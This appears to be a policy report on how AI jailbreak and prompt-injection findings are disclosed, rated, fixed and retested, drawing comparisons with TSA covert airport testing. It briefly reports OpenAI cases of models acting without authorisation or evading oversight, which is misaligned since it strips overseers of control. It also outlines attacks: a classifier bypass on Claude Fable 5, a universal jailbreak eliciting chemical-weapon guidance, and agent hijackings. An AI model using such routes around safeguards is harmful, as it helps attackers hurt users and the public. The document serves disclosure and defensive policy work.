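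OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of such hijacking in its public Safety Bug Bounty only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time, so an attack that works 3% of the time wouldn't qualify. The rule saves reviewers a lot of work, because an attack that works half the time will almost always succeed at least once in five tries. It makes sense as a condition for payment, but OpenAI should still investigate a less reliable attack if it could reach a million users.

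### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Better statistics don't help when people disagree about what a safeguard is for. On 9 June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a way past them. The US government learned of the researchers' report and imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July.

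Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the researchers' report on Anthropic's model Fable. In a post quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), she says that Fable refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and that the researchers then turned its output, partly by hand, into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic confirms in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

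Anthropic considered the finding minor because weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Its classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. In its view, Amazon's technique got past the blocks on requests in that margin, but not the blocks on dangerous ones. Moussouris told The Atlantic that this was just "the model working as intended", according to another post by Willison.

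The government's reasons are harder to establish. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive and concerns about Chinese access to Mythos 5 alarmed the administration. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards. Officials may have reasoned that if one rewording got past the classifiers, another might unlock everything Mythos could do. Anthropic answered that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and had found none.

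Anthropic was probably right that the flaw gave an attacker very little, though much of the evidence comes from its own tests. Moussouris said the company wasn't paying her, but it had given her the report and asked for her assessment. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who spoke to technical staff involved, also told Axios that the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. But "working as intended" goes too far, because the safeguard failed when Fable refused the direct request and then did much the same work under another description.

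Anthropic fixed the problem anyway. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic responded differently to a jailbreaker known as Pliny, who publicly claimed to have broken Fable's safeguards around the time of its launch. The company replied that the technique hadn't bypassed its classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. It also said the posted material gave no meaningful help with sophisticated attacks, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Both are small sites, and neither cites an independent test. The main question is how much the material would help an attacker, because if an answer is dangerous, it matters little whether the model's own training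 or a separate classifier should have stopped it.

In July, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should and shouldn't block. Anthropic considers repairing known vulnerabilities benign. It considers finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find low-risk, though the classifiers still block many such requests. It wants to prevent users from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. If this list had existed in June, the two sides could at least have argued about which category Amazon's finding belonged in.

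### Who judges the report

Amazon's chief executive could reach the White House, but most testers have to use whatever channel the developer offers. Suppose the 3-in-100 attack is a jailbreak that gets a model to give detailed advice on making a weapon.

If a developer's internal red team finds a possible flaw, the company decides whether it is one. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes such work at Microsoft on more than 100 products. A tester whose finding the company rejects can go to a more senior manager or become a whistleblower. Outsiders usually hear of the finding only if the company publishes it. OpenAI has introduced a framework for investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation or try to evade oversight. It initially released six cases, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's model used 'jailbreak-like instructions'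 to ignore constraints*.

A **contracted tester** is more independent but has little more power. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. A contractor can refuse further work or, if its contract allows, publish its findings.

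FAR.AI also publishes comparisons, which can embarrass a developer without revealing the attack method. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. Safeguards that held in that test can still fail elsewhere, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

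A **government institute**, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reaches its own judgement. If a developer rejects its finding, the institute can take the evidence to officials with legal powers. But it needs access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic describes early access for government testers as its own commitment. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

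In a bug bounty, the developer writes the rules, judges the report and decides on the reward. The weapon jailbreak would fall outside most of these programmes.

| Programme | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account bans | Jailbreaks, and content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable safety impact |
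| OpenAI, private biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its biosafety challenge | Anything else, though partial successes may earn a smaller award |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme | Possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Other kinds of jailbreak, such as getting the model to reveal its standing instructions |
| Google, vulnerability programmes | Security flaws and some kinds of abuse | Jailbreaks and objectionable model output |
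| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Conventional security flaws | "Model issues", which go to an email address |

OpenAI selects participants for its private biology bounty from applicants. The company has doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers all their prompts and findings. The Anthropic programme for chemical, biological and nuclear risks forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. In either programme, a participant whose report is rejected can't show the evidence to another expert without permission.

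Anthropic's cyber programme is unpaid but much more open. Anyone can submit without such an agreement, publish at a time agreed with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the Fable dispute. The timing of the programme's launch makes that plausible, though recipes for biological weapons also require more secrecy than most software flaws.

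Google says of its programme, "we buy bugs, not silence". It received over 140 AI reports in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to reduce the problem, a rate similar to its wider programme's. Google later launched a separate AI programme after admitting that the existing programme's scope "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

A developer may never assess a report from an outside researcher who has no contract with it. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address it gives for model issues. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried Google's in-product feedback buttons, but they got no acknowledgement and had no way to describe the method.

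They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence, because a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They offer no evidence that this was SpaceXAI's reason. A small or disorganised safety team would produce the same silence.

### Safe harbour for outside researchers

A researcher without a contract also risks punishment for testing. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the terms of service of popular AI systems prohibited much of this work. They knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do such research, so it can't show how often suspensions happen or how many other people the rules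 deter.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed two commitments for AI developers. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. That policy would typically require prompt reporting and confidentiality for about 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer also tries not to suspend the researcher's account and offers an appeal if it does. Under the proposal, the developer must not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had at the time.

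An attacker could claim to be a researcher to get either protection. This matters less for the legal promise, because a court can look afterwards at what the person did with the results. The account exemption has to apply before anyone knows that. Longpre and colleagues suggest having universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers and take responsibility for misuse. This would help academics more than researchers without an institution, and a developer could still leave its critics off the list of approved bodies.

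A developer's promise also can't protect a researcher from criminal charges. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research. But its definition of that research covers work on security flaws, and may not include a test that makes a model produce abusive text.

OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that hosts bug bounties, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Adoption is voluntary, as it is for the company's older safe harbour for software research. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), an unverified count by one researcher, found that 171 of 590 programmes (29%) had adopted the older version. If developers adopt the AI version at a similar rate, most researchers will still depend on each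 company's own terms.

### A shared place to report

A safe harbour protects the researcher but doesn't oblige anyone to respond to the report. In 2025 Longpre and other colleagues proposed a standard flaw report and a "Disclosure Coordination Center", according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). The standard report would make flaws easier to reproduce and rank. The centre would send each report to every affected developer and track what they did about the flaw. Reports would go to several developers because a flaw in one model often exists in others.

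Google maintains that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. If so, a 90-day limit could run out before the fix is ready, as it could with airport scanners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and Anthropic's new classifier took about two weeks. But that classifier blocked only one technique, so it doesn't show that every developer can stop a universal jailbreak as quickly. The centre could set the deadline case by case and, as in Project Zero's trial, leave technical details out of its public notices.

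Sharing a jailbreak with more companies also makes a leak more likely, and the centre would be an attractive target for thieves. The centre could limit the damage by sending full prompts only to developers whose models fail a test.

Parts of this system now exist. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated disclosures of software vulnerabilities since 1988. FLARE-AI is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond. The US government is also setting up a vulnerability clearinghouse, and Axios expects it to handle reports of jailbreaks.

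### Agreeing on how serious a jailbreak is

In 2024 there was little agreement even on what AI red-teaming was. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed recent exercises and research, argued that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", and offered a list of questions to guide future exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still found a "critical disconnect" between AI red-teaming and established cybersecurity practice.

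Since the Fable dispute, developers have started to agree on how to rate findings. Anthropic's draft scale, written with feedback from partners including Amazon, scores a cyber jailbreak on four things: how far it takes attackers beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can learn the technique. The total sets a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the rating is zero regardless of the other scores.

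The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, later proposed a similar scale for use across companies. It invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the scale in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools keeps developers from treating trivial findings as emergencies. But if five companies' models all give the same harmful answer, each company can point to the other four and rate its own flaw at zero. The bounty programme behind 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* does nearly the opposite, giving a technique 4 of 10 possible points just for working on every vendor and model tested. A shared reporting centre would need both scores, because Anthropic's scale measures the danger that one model adds, while 0DIN's gives weight to how many companies have something to fix.

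A developer that grades flaws in its own models can still lower the score, because whoever scores a report also chooses which existing tools to compare it with. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules and let testers appeal to an independent expert. To overrule the expert, a developer would need its leadership's approval and would have to count the case in its published statistics.

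## Owners, deadlines and retests at the Transportation Security Administration

Even a finding that nobody disputes needs an owner, a deadline and a retest. TSA has run covert tests at US airports for two decades. It began in September 2002 and ran more than 20,000 tests in under five years, according to GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008). The test results are secret, but GAO has published much about what TSA did with them.

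### Forty-three recommendations

TSA's Office of Inspection ran the national tests, and a separate office, Security Operations, ran the checkpoints. The testers regularly briefed TSA's Administrator and gave him written reports with recommendations. The Administrator and senior officials at Security Operations said they considered what the testers told them. But they had no process to ensure that they considered every recommendation, and they didn't systematically record why they accepted or rejected one.

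Between March 2003 and June 2007, Inspection made 43 recommendations to Security Operations, on subjects such as extra training and clearer screening procedures. Security Operations acted on 25 of them (58%). For the other 18, it either did nothing or took steps that had no clear connection to the recommendation. Neither office was tracking the recommendations, and Security Operations worked out what had happened to them because GAO asked.

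Acting on 58% of the recommendations isn't necessarily bad. GAO accepted that TSA has to weigh security against cost and customer service, and that some recommendations may not be feasible. TSA may have been sensible to accept the risk for some of the 18 it didn't act on. But without written reasons, nobody could tell which recommendations TSA had rejected and which it had forgotten.

It is also unclear how much the 25 achieved. When Inspection recommended more training and Security Operations provided it, neither office ran follow-up covert tests to see whether screeners had improved. Officials said they had other ways to check but gave GAO no specifics. DHS, TSA's parent department, replied that covert tests were only one of many inputs, alongside intelligence and staff feedback. That is a fair reason not to change a procedure after every failed test, but it doesn't explain why nobody retested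 the procedures TSA did change.

TSA agreed to all five of GAO's recommendations. It built a database to track Inspection's recommendations, issued a directive on how to handle them, and set up a team to study whether changes worked. The team's first study covered bomb-detection drills that Inspection had recommended. GAO then closed all five as implemented, relying largely on TSA's description of what it had done.

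The problem had returned by 2015. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that TSA reviewed how it managed vulnerabilities that year and found that its processes were scattered and didn't provide enough visibility or accountability to get them closed. Inspection officials said they hadn't known what resources other offices had and couldn't compel those offices to share them. Another GAO review, summarised by FEDweek, found that TSA neither required airport staff to carry out national recommendations from one of its covert-testing programmes nor tracked whether they did. Someone needs the authority to act when a database shows that a recommendation is overdue.

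### The inspector general's tests in 2015 and 2017

In 2015 the DHS inspector general's investigators tested checkpoints at eight airports. The Washington Times (2015) reported that they blamed the failures on technology, human error and TSA's own procedures, and quoted Inspector General John Roth as saying that his office had found "layers of security simply missing". The official failure rate is classified, but a figure of 95% reached the press, and Bannister (2017) repeats it in *Failure rate of US airport security screenings is higher than 70%*.

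Roth testified that the Secretary summoned TSA's senior leadership within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results. TSA's acting head lost his job after the leak in June. Retraining and new procedures followed on the Secretary's orders.

The inspector general's office tested checkpoints again in 2017. Its public summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (DHS OIG, 2017), gives no failure rate. An unnamed source told ABC News that screeners, their equipment or their procedures had failed more than half the time. When the reporters asked whether the rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark" (Kerley and Cook, 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). The reporters suggested the 80% figure, so the true rate could easily have been 70% or 90%.

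Press reports put detection at 5% in 2015 and 20% two years later, but detection may not have improved that much, because the two rounds may have used different test items or hiding places. The scope of these tests does change, and DHS OIG (2015) described a 2011 round on an earlier generation of body scanners as far broader than the 2015 one. To measure the effect of the Secretary's orders, his department would have had to repeat the 2015 tests in the same form, with the same mix of items.

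Both rounds of testing found weaknesses in people, equipment and procedures. Retraining can reach every screener in a few months, but it can't correct a scanner's inability to detect certain items. Fixing the scanners requires several offices to work together for years, long after the emergency meetings have ended.

### Six steps without dates

TSA created its Security Vulnerability Management Process in 2015 to organise such repairs. The process works as follows:

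1. Inspection, or another TSA office, submits a vulnerability.
2. A strategy office under the Administrator's chief of staff sends it to one of two groups. Terrorism risks to the whole transport sector, and risks to TSA's ability to do its job, go to a committee of the assistant administrators who lead TSA's offices. Everything else goes to a team with members from each office.
3. The group identifies which offices the vulnerability affects, and one of them becomes the "vulnerability owner".
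4. The owner analyses the problem, looks for links with other known vulnerabilities, gets a plan approved, carries it out and reports on progress.
5. The group compares the remaining risk with the amount TSA is willing to accept, and closes the vulnerability if the risk is low enough.
6. In some cases, Inspection then runs covert tests on the fix.

This was an improvement, because a committee of assistant administrators can commit staff and money from several offices, which the testers couldn't do. But retesting should come before closing a vulnerability, not after, because otherwise the group has to estimate the remaining risk without the best evidence about it.

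GAO also found that the strategy office, which was responsible for enforcing deadlines, hadn't set time frames or milestones for the process. The charter didn't say how the office should monitor progress or who should escalate a stalled case.

By September 2018 Inspection had submitted nine vulnerabilities, three of which directly concerned the screening of passengers or checked bags.

| Number | Time since submission | Status in September 2018 |
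|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed after 2 years | The responsible office had changed its policy |
| 5 | 9, 9, 18, 26 and 30 months | Had owners; work on a fix was under way for three |
| 3 | 4, 5 and 7 months | Had waited all that time for an owner |

GAO is harsher in its summary, where it says the process hadn't resolved any vulnerability. It apparently doesn't count the one TSA closed through a policy change. Six of the nine vulnerabilities were at most 18 months old, so TSA had had less time to fix them. Three reached two years, and TSA closed one of those. That is too few cases to calculate a half-life.

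The delay in assigning owners is harder to excuse, because TSA can assign a problem to an office in one meeting, while designing a new scanner may take years. TSA officials told GAO that all three vulnerabilities got owners in September 2018, while the audit was still under way. The timing may be a coincidence, but it suggests that TSA could have assigned them earlier. For two of the five vulnerabilities that already had owners, TSA's records were too incomplete for GAO to determine how long the assignment had taken.

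TSA officials said some repairs were slow because they involved many offices or needed new technology. They said one had stalled for more than two years partly because of changes in the agency's leadership in 2016, and another had stalled for as long because of staff changes in the office responsible for it. They also pointed out that the agency could compensate for a vulnerability with other measures until it was fixed. For example, after Inspection found explosives specialists using screening equipment incorrectly to clear passengers, it helped Security Operations send airports interim guidance.

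The last point is a good one, so the ages in the table overstate how long passengers went without any protection. The argument about complexity justifies long deadlines, but not the absence of deadlines. GAO suggested that managers set a longer timetable at the start and adjust it if they ran into difficulties. Turnover is a reason to have milestones, because a manager who begins a two-year repair will often leave before it is finished. If the new manager inherits a plan with dates, people notice when the work stops.

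### A procedure that changed

Covert tests have led to at least one change that most people who fly in the United States have seen. In early 2016 Security Operations analysed how screeners X-rayed passengers' belongings, using results from its own tests, Inspection's and the inspector general's. It found that X-ray operators repeatedly had trouble judging certain categories of object, given the time they had and the mental effort the images required.

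Security Operations then tested a new procedure at several airports. Passengers took electronics larger than a mobile phone out of their bags, and screeners advised them to take out organic materials too, to make the X-ray image less cluttered. Screeners also followed more targeted rules for searching bags. According to TSA's documents, detection improved in the pilot. By September 2018 the agency had added the procedure to its standard instructions and trained screeners nationwide.

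This finding had advantages that most of the nine lacked. The office that analysed the tests also ran the checkpoints, so it didn't have to wait for a committee to find an owner. Its analysis identified the task screeners were failing at, which suggested a specific remedy. The remedy didn't require new machines, though it caused passengers some delay and inconvenience. TSA tested it before introducing it everywhere.

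The evidence that it worked is limited, because TSA ran the pilot itself and the public version of GAO's report gives no detection rates. The analysis was also a one-off. Security Operations had no regular process for studying test results nationwide, although it kept them in a database. Officials said they lacked the resources and had designed the programme to give data to individual airports. But an airport that sees only its own few failures may not notice a pattern that is obvious in the national results.

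### How tests become easier

Local staff ran many of TSA's tests at their own airports, and these tended to be easier than tests by outsiders.

In 2015 a contractor repeated the covert tests that airport staff had been running, and screeners did worse. TSA concluded that the earlier results had probably overstated screeners' performance, partly because airports had trouble keeping the tests secret. It replaced the programme in 2016. About 80 local teams continued to test their own airports, but six headquarters teams, with about 30 staff in total, now ran some of the same tests around the country. If the two sets of results differed by more than a secret number of percentage points, TSA treated the local results as unreliable.

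GAO compared the two using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. The results for checked baggage were close enough. At checkpoints, the local teams recorded higher detection in each of three six-month periods, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit every time, although it had generally narrowed by early 2018.

The auditors found some likely reasons for the gap when they visited airports. At one, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, and staff said this was routine. A screener at another airport said he and his colleagues often knew a test was in progress because the testers always used the same bag. Local teams also bought some of the materials and built the test items themselves, so some test bombs were easier to spot than others. Screeners passed all of the few local tests that GAO watched, but GAO saw numerous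 failures when headquarters teams did the testing.

If screeners can recognise tests, a useless fix can look successful. Suppose screeners find 40% of test items when they don't know about a test and 90% when they do. If they recognise half of the local tests, the recorded detection rate is 65%. Now suppose TSA retrains everyone and the training does no good, but screeners recognise 80% of the tests because the coordinator has started to attend more often. The recorded rate rises to 80%, and managers conclude that the training worked.

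TSA also reported the local results every quarter to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, as a measure of screener performance. OMB had no way of knowing how unreliable the results were. In October 2018, TSA told OMB that it was reviewing the quality of the results and expected to have new measures by fiscal year 2020.

Starting in fiscal year 2018, TSA included the gap between local and headquarters test results in the performance reviews of its airport security directors. This gave directors a reason to make local tests harder. But a director could also narrow the gap by warning screeners about headquarters tests, which would make those tests easier to pass. GAO doesn't report that anyone did this, but directors have the opportunity. TSA notifies them and the local police before covert tests begin because a tester who looks like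 a bomber could otherwise get hurt.

The Office of Inspection limited this risk by giving short notice. In 2008 it told the airport police about half an hour before a test and the security director five minutes before. Ten years later, its teams tested several checkpoints at the same time and left after the first round, because they couldn't reliably stop news of the test from spreading. Individual testers also couldn't return to the same airport within a set period, in case screeners recognised them.

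Independent testers can't always prevent tip-offs either. The TSA message that described covert testers to airport staff compromised a round of the inspector general's tests in 2006. This is another reason to record who knew about a test, and when.

### Recording the wrong cause

The fix for a failed test depends on why the test failed, and TSA has had trouble recording the reasons for failures for as long as it has run tests.

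In the programme that GAO examined in 2008, Inspection's testers wrote down what happened but didn't systematically enter the cause in their database. TSA (2008) defended this, saying that failures can be complex and a detailed explanation captures more than a single entry. That is true of any one failure, but it is hard to count causes across thousands of written explanations.

Inspection kept its worst records on equipment failures. If a metal detector or an explosives detector didn't respond to the test item, Inspection declared the test invalid and didn't record the equipment as the cause. Officials argued that the simulated bomb might have been badly made, and that a DHS laboratory was responsible for checking the machines. But GAO pointed out that the laboratory didn't test machines in use at airports. None of Inspection's 43 recommendations concerned screening equipment, which may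 well be because it didn't record equipment as a cause of failure.

By 2017, Security Operations required its testers to assign each failure to one of three causes: the screener didn't know what to do (knowledge), did it incorrectly (skill), or didn't treat it as important enough (value). The testers GAO observed chose the same cause for most failures and said they picked it by default after ruling out the other two. An evaluation by DHS's science directorate had already found that testers were unsure what the three causes meant. Security Operations began to write better guidance but suspended the work in 2018, when TSA was transferring the programme to Inspection.

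TSA hasn't disclosed which cause was the default, but an invented example shows the harm a default can do. Suppose that of 100 failures, 40 are due to a lack of knowledge, 40 to a lack of skill and 20 to value, meaning the screener didn't care enough about the procedures. The testers recognise only half of the knowledge and skill problems and record the rest as value. The database then shows 20 failures of knowledge, 20 of skill and 60 of value. A manager who trusts it will spend most of the budget on persuading screeners that the procedures matter. That addresses only a fifth of the failures, and the other screeners, who already cared, may resent it.

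All three causes also place the fault with the screener. No main category covered a machine that couldn't detect the item or a procedure that didn't tell screeners to look in the right place. This made some sense for Security Operations, which was testing how well screeners followed existing procedures. But the inspector general also kept finding weaknesses in equipment and procedures, and a manager who looked only at the three causes would have missed them.

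US law encourages the same bias by requiring a screener who fails a covert test to complete remedial training before returning to that task. This is reasonable if the screener was at fault, but the training counts as a completed corrective action even when any screener would have failed the test. TSA could therefore record a completed corrective action for every failed test without fixing the underlying problem.

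Testers would do better to record what they saw separately from why they think it happened. "The operator looked at the image for four seconds and cleared the bag" is an observation that others can check later. The cause can stay "unknown" until someone has tested another explanation, for example by showing the same image to ten experienced operators. If eight of them also clear the bag, retraining the first operator won't help much.

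### What the closed recommendations show

GAO made nine recommendations in 2019, and TSA agreed with all of them. By the end of 2020, TSA had done enough for GAO to close all nine as implemented, according to the status page for GAO's *Aviation Security*.

The new charter for the vulnerability process, which TSA revised twice in 2019, adds most of what was missing. The executive committee must name an owner and plan the repair within 60 days of a submission. The three vulnerabilities that had no owner in 2018 would all have missed this deadline. Each vulnerability also gets an executive sponsor. TSA reviews every case quarterly and sends those that miss their milestones to a group that includes the Administrator and his deputy.

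TSA also replaced the tests. Its own review concluded that neither the local results nor the headquarters results used to judge them were reliable enough for national analysis. In March 2020 it introduced Index Testing, in which specially trained teams use standard test items at a sample of airports chosen to represent the whole country. The aim is to measure how often screeners detect certain items, track those rates over time, and learn why tests fail. From April 2020, the results went to the vulnerability process and to airport security directors. TSA also clarified the three definitions used to record causes and built a system in which testers choose from a preset list that matches the procedure under test.

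TSA could use Index Testing to check whether a national fix has worked, which it couldn't do reliably with its earlier programmes. The early results may be a poor baseline, because testing began in the month the pandemic emptied US airports. Standard test items make results comparable from year to year, but screeners who see the same items often enough will learn to recognise them, much as airlines could prepare for the FAA's standard test objects. TSA could keep some items constant to measure the trend and change others to see whether screeners can detect unfamiliar ones.

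GAO was right to close the recommendations, because it had asked for procedures and TSA wrote them. It closed the one on deadlines after seeing a revised charter, and the one on escalation after seeing a further revision. But GAO concluded only that TSA was "better positioned" to make progress, and its status page lists no vulnerability that TSA fixed under the new rules. The closures that followed the 2008 report are a reason for caution, because TSA found serious gaps in its process again in 2015.

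In August 2022, DHS OIG (2022) reported that covert tests of checked-baggage screening had found weaknesses in screeners' performance, procedures and equipment, and made three recommendations. Screening still had problems, then, but good testers will nearly always find some. Without the detection rates, an outsider can't tell whether screening was better or worse than before.

The escalation rule also goes no higher than the Administrator. The Secretary of Homeland Security had authority over the disputed shoe policy, so a quarterly review inside TSA couldn't have reversed it.

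TSA could largely show whether findings get fixed without revealing the vulnerabilities themselves. GAO's public report gave the number of open vulnerabilities, their ages and how many had owners. TSA could publish the same figures every year, along with how many milestones it had missed and how many fixes had passed a retest. If the new process works, publishing these figures would help TSA's reputation.

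### A record for one finding

The record below follows an invented finding from report to closure. It uses TSA's 60-day limit for naming an owner, but puts the retest before closure.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | Screeners missed a simulated bomb in a hollow book, inside a carry-on bag, in 14 of 20 tests at 10 airports |
| Report | Day 0, from the headquarters test team. Original severity: high. Only the testers can edit this entry |
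| Owner and sponsor | Day 21. Owner: head of checkpoint procedures. Sponsor: assistant administrator for operations. Their successors inherit both roles |
| What happened | In 11 of the misses, the operator viewed the image and cleared the bag. In 3, the operator never stopped the belt |
| Probable cause | For the 11, a cluttered image: 8 of 10 experienced operators also cleared it. For the 3, unknown |
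| Compensating measure | Day 30. Screeners search by hand any bag that contains a large book. In 10 tests on day 40, they found 8 bombs |
| Planned fix | Passengers take large books out of their bags, and operators practise on images of hollow ones |
| Milestones | Pilot at 5 airports by day 120, decision by day 180, all airports by day 300 |
| Missed milestone | The pilot was late on day 120. On day 127 the sponsor told the deputy administrator, who lent the owner two trainers and set a new date of day 150 |
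| Retest | Day 330, unannounced, by testers whom the owner didn't choose. 40 tests, half with a book and half with another hollow object. Pass mark, set on day 21: 28. Screeners found 33 |
| Advance knowledge | Airport police, 30 minutes before. Security director, 5 minutes before |
| Remaining risk | Screeners still miss about one in six. The assistant administrators accept this until day 700 |
| Closure | Day 340, by the committee, with the retest results attached. Next retest by day 700 |

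The committee should set the pass mark before the owner starts work, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. With too few tests, a weak fix can pass by chance. With 40 tests and a pass mark of 28, a fix that raises detection to 80% will pass about 96% of the time, and one that raises it only to 50% will pass less than 1% of the time. With 5 tests and a pass mark of 4, the weaker fix would pass about 19% of the time.

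## Fixing an AI model and checking that the fix holds

An AI developer that accepts a finding can retrain the model, change the software around it, or change who may use it. The simplest repairs can stop a reported attack within hours but leave most variations of it working, so a retest has to cover those variations too.

### Six kinds of fix

The table runs roughly from the cheapest fix to the most expensive. The times are rough estimates, and companies divide the work differently.

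| Fix | What it repairs | Time | What it can break | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Mistakes the model makes because nobody told it what to do | Hours | Other behaviour that the new wording affects | Product team, or a customer who builds on the model |
| Input and output filters | Recognisable kinds of dangerous request or answer | Days to weeks | Harmless requests that look similar | Safeguards team |
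| Account enforcement | Repeated misuse by one person | Minutes, once someone notices | Access for users banned by mistake | Policy enforcement staff |
| Narrower tool permissions | The damage a hijacked agent can do | Days to weeks | Tasks the agent can no longer finish alone | Product engineers, or the customer |
| Further training | The model's own tendencies | Weeks to months | Unrelated skills, and willingness to help | Research and training teams |
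| Restricted access | Nothing in the model, but fewer people can reach the weakness | Days | Access for legitimate users | Senior management |

A developer gives its model standing instructions before each conversation, in text that users normally don't see. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI uses these instructions to tell an agent when it must ask the user before taking a risky action, so that the company can update the rules quickly. But the model also reads the attacker's text, and a well-written attack can override the instructions.

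Filters work best on narrow subjects. Anthropic runs a filter for nuclear misuse that came from a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and says early data suggest it works well on real conversations. Few people have an innocent need for the answers it blocks. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions, so a filter blocks more harmless requests, as Fable 5's does.

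Banning accounts works against attackers who need many attempts, but it does little against someone who copies a finished jailbreak and uses it once. It also doesn't help with prompt injection, where the account belongs to the victim.

Narrower permissions limit the harm even when an attack fools the model. In 2026 an automated attacker built by OpenAI took over an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. The attacker got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). If the operator had set the minimum at what it paid for the item, the attack would have done almost no harm.

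Further training is the only fix in the table that changes the model itself. Afterwards the developer has to repeat its other tests, because training that makes a model more cautious about one subject can make it less useful on others.

Restricted access suits models that are useful to trusted users but dangerous if misused. For example, OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* offers advanced cybersecurity models only to defenders the company has approved. A developer can also withhold a model altogether, but that usually means giving up far more.

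A company that builds a product on someone else's model can't retrain it, which is one reason for the 38% resolution rate in Cobalt's AI tests. Developers that publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) also lose most of these options. Anyone can download the weights, cheaply remove the model's training to refuse, and switch off the filters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the developer can't patch downloaded copies.

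### What government testers got fixed

In July 2025 CAISI, the US institute, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. The testers found two vulnerabilities that looked useless at first because other protections blocked their use. They then combined these with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

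OpenAI probably fixed the problem so quickly partly because the attack chain depended on conventional software flaws, which engineers know how to patch. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also made the agent harder to hijack. If it didn't, another software flaw could make the same kind of attack possible again.

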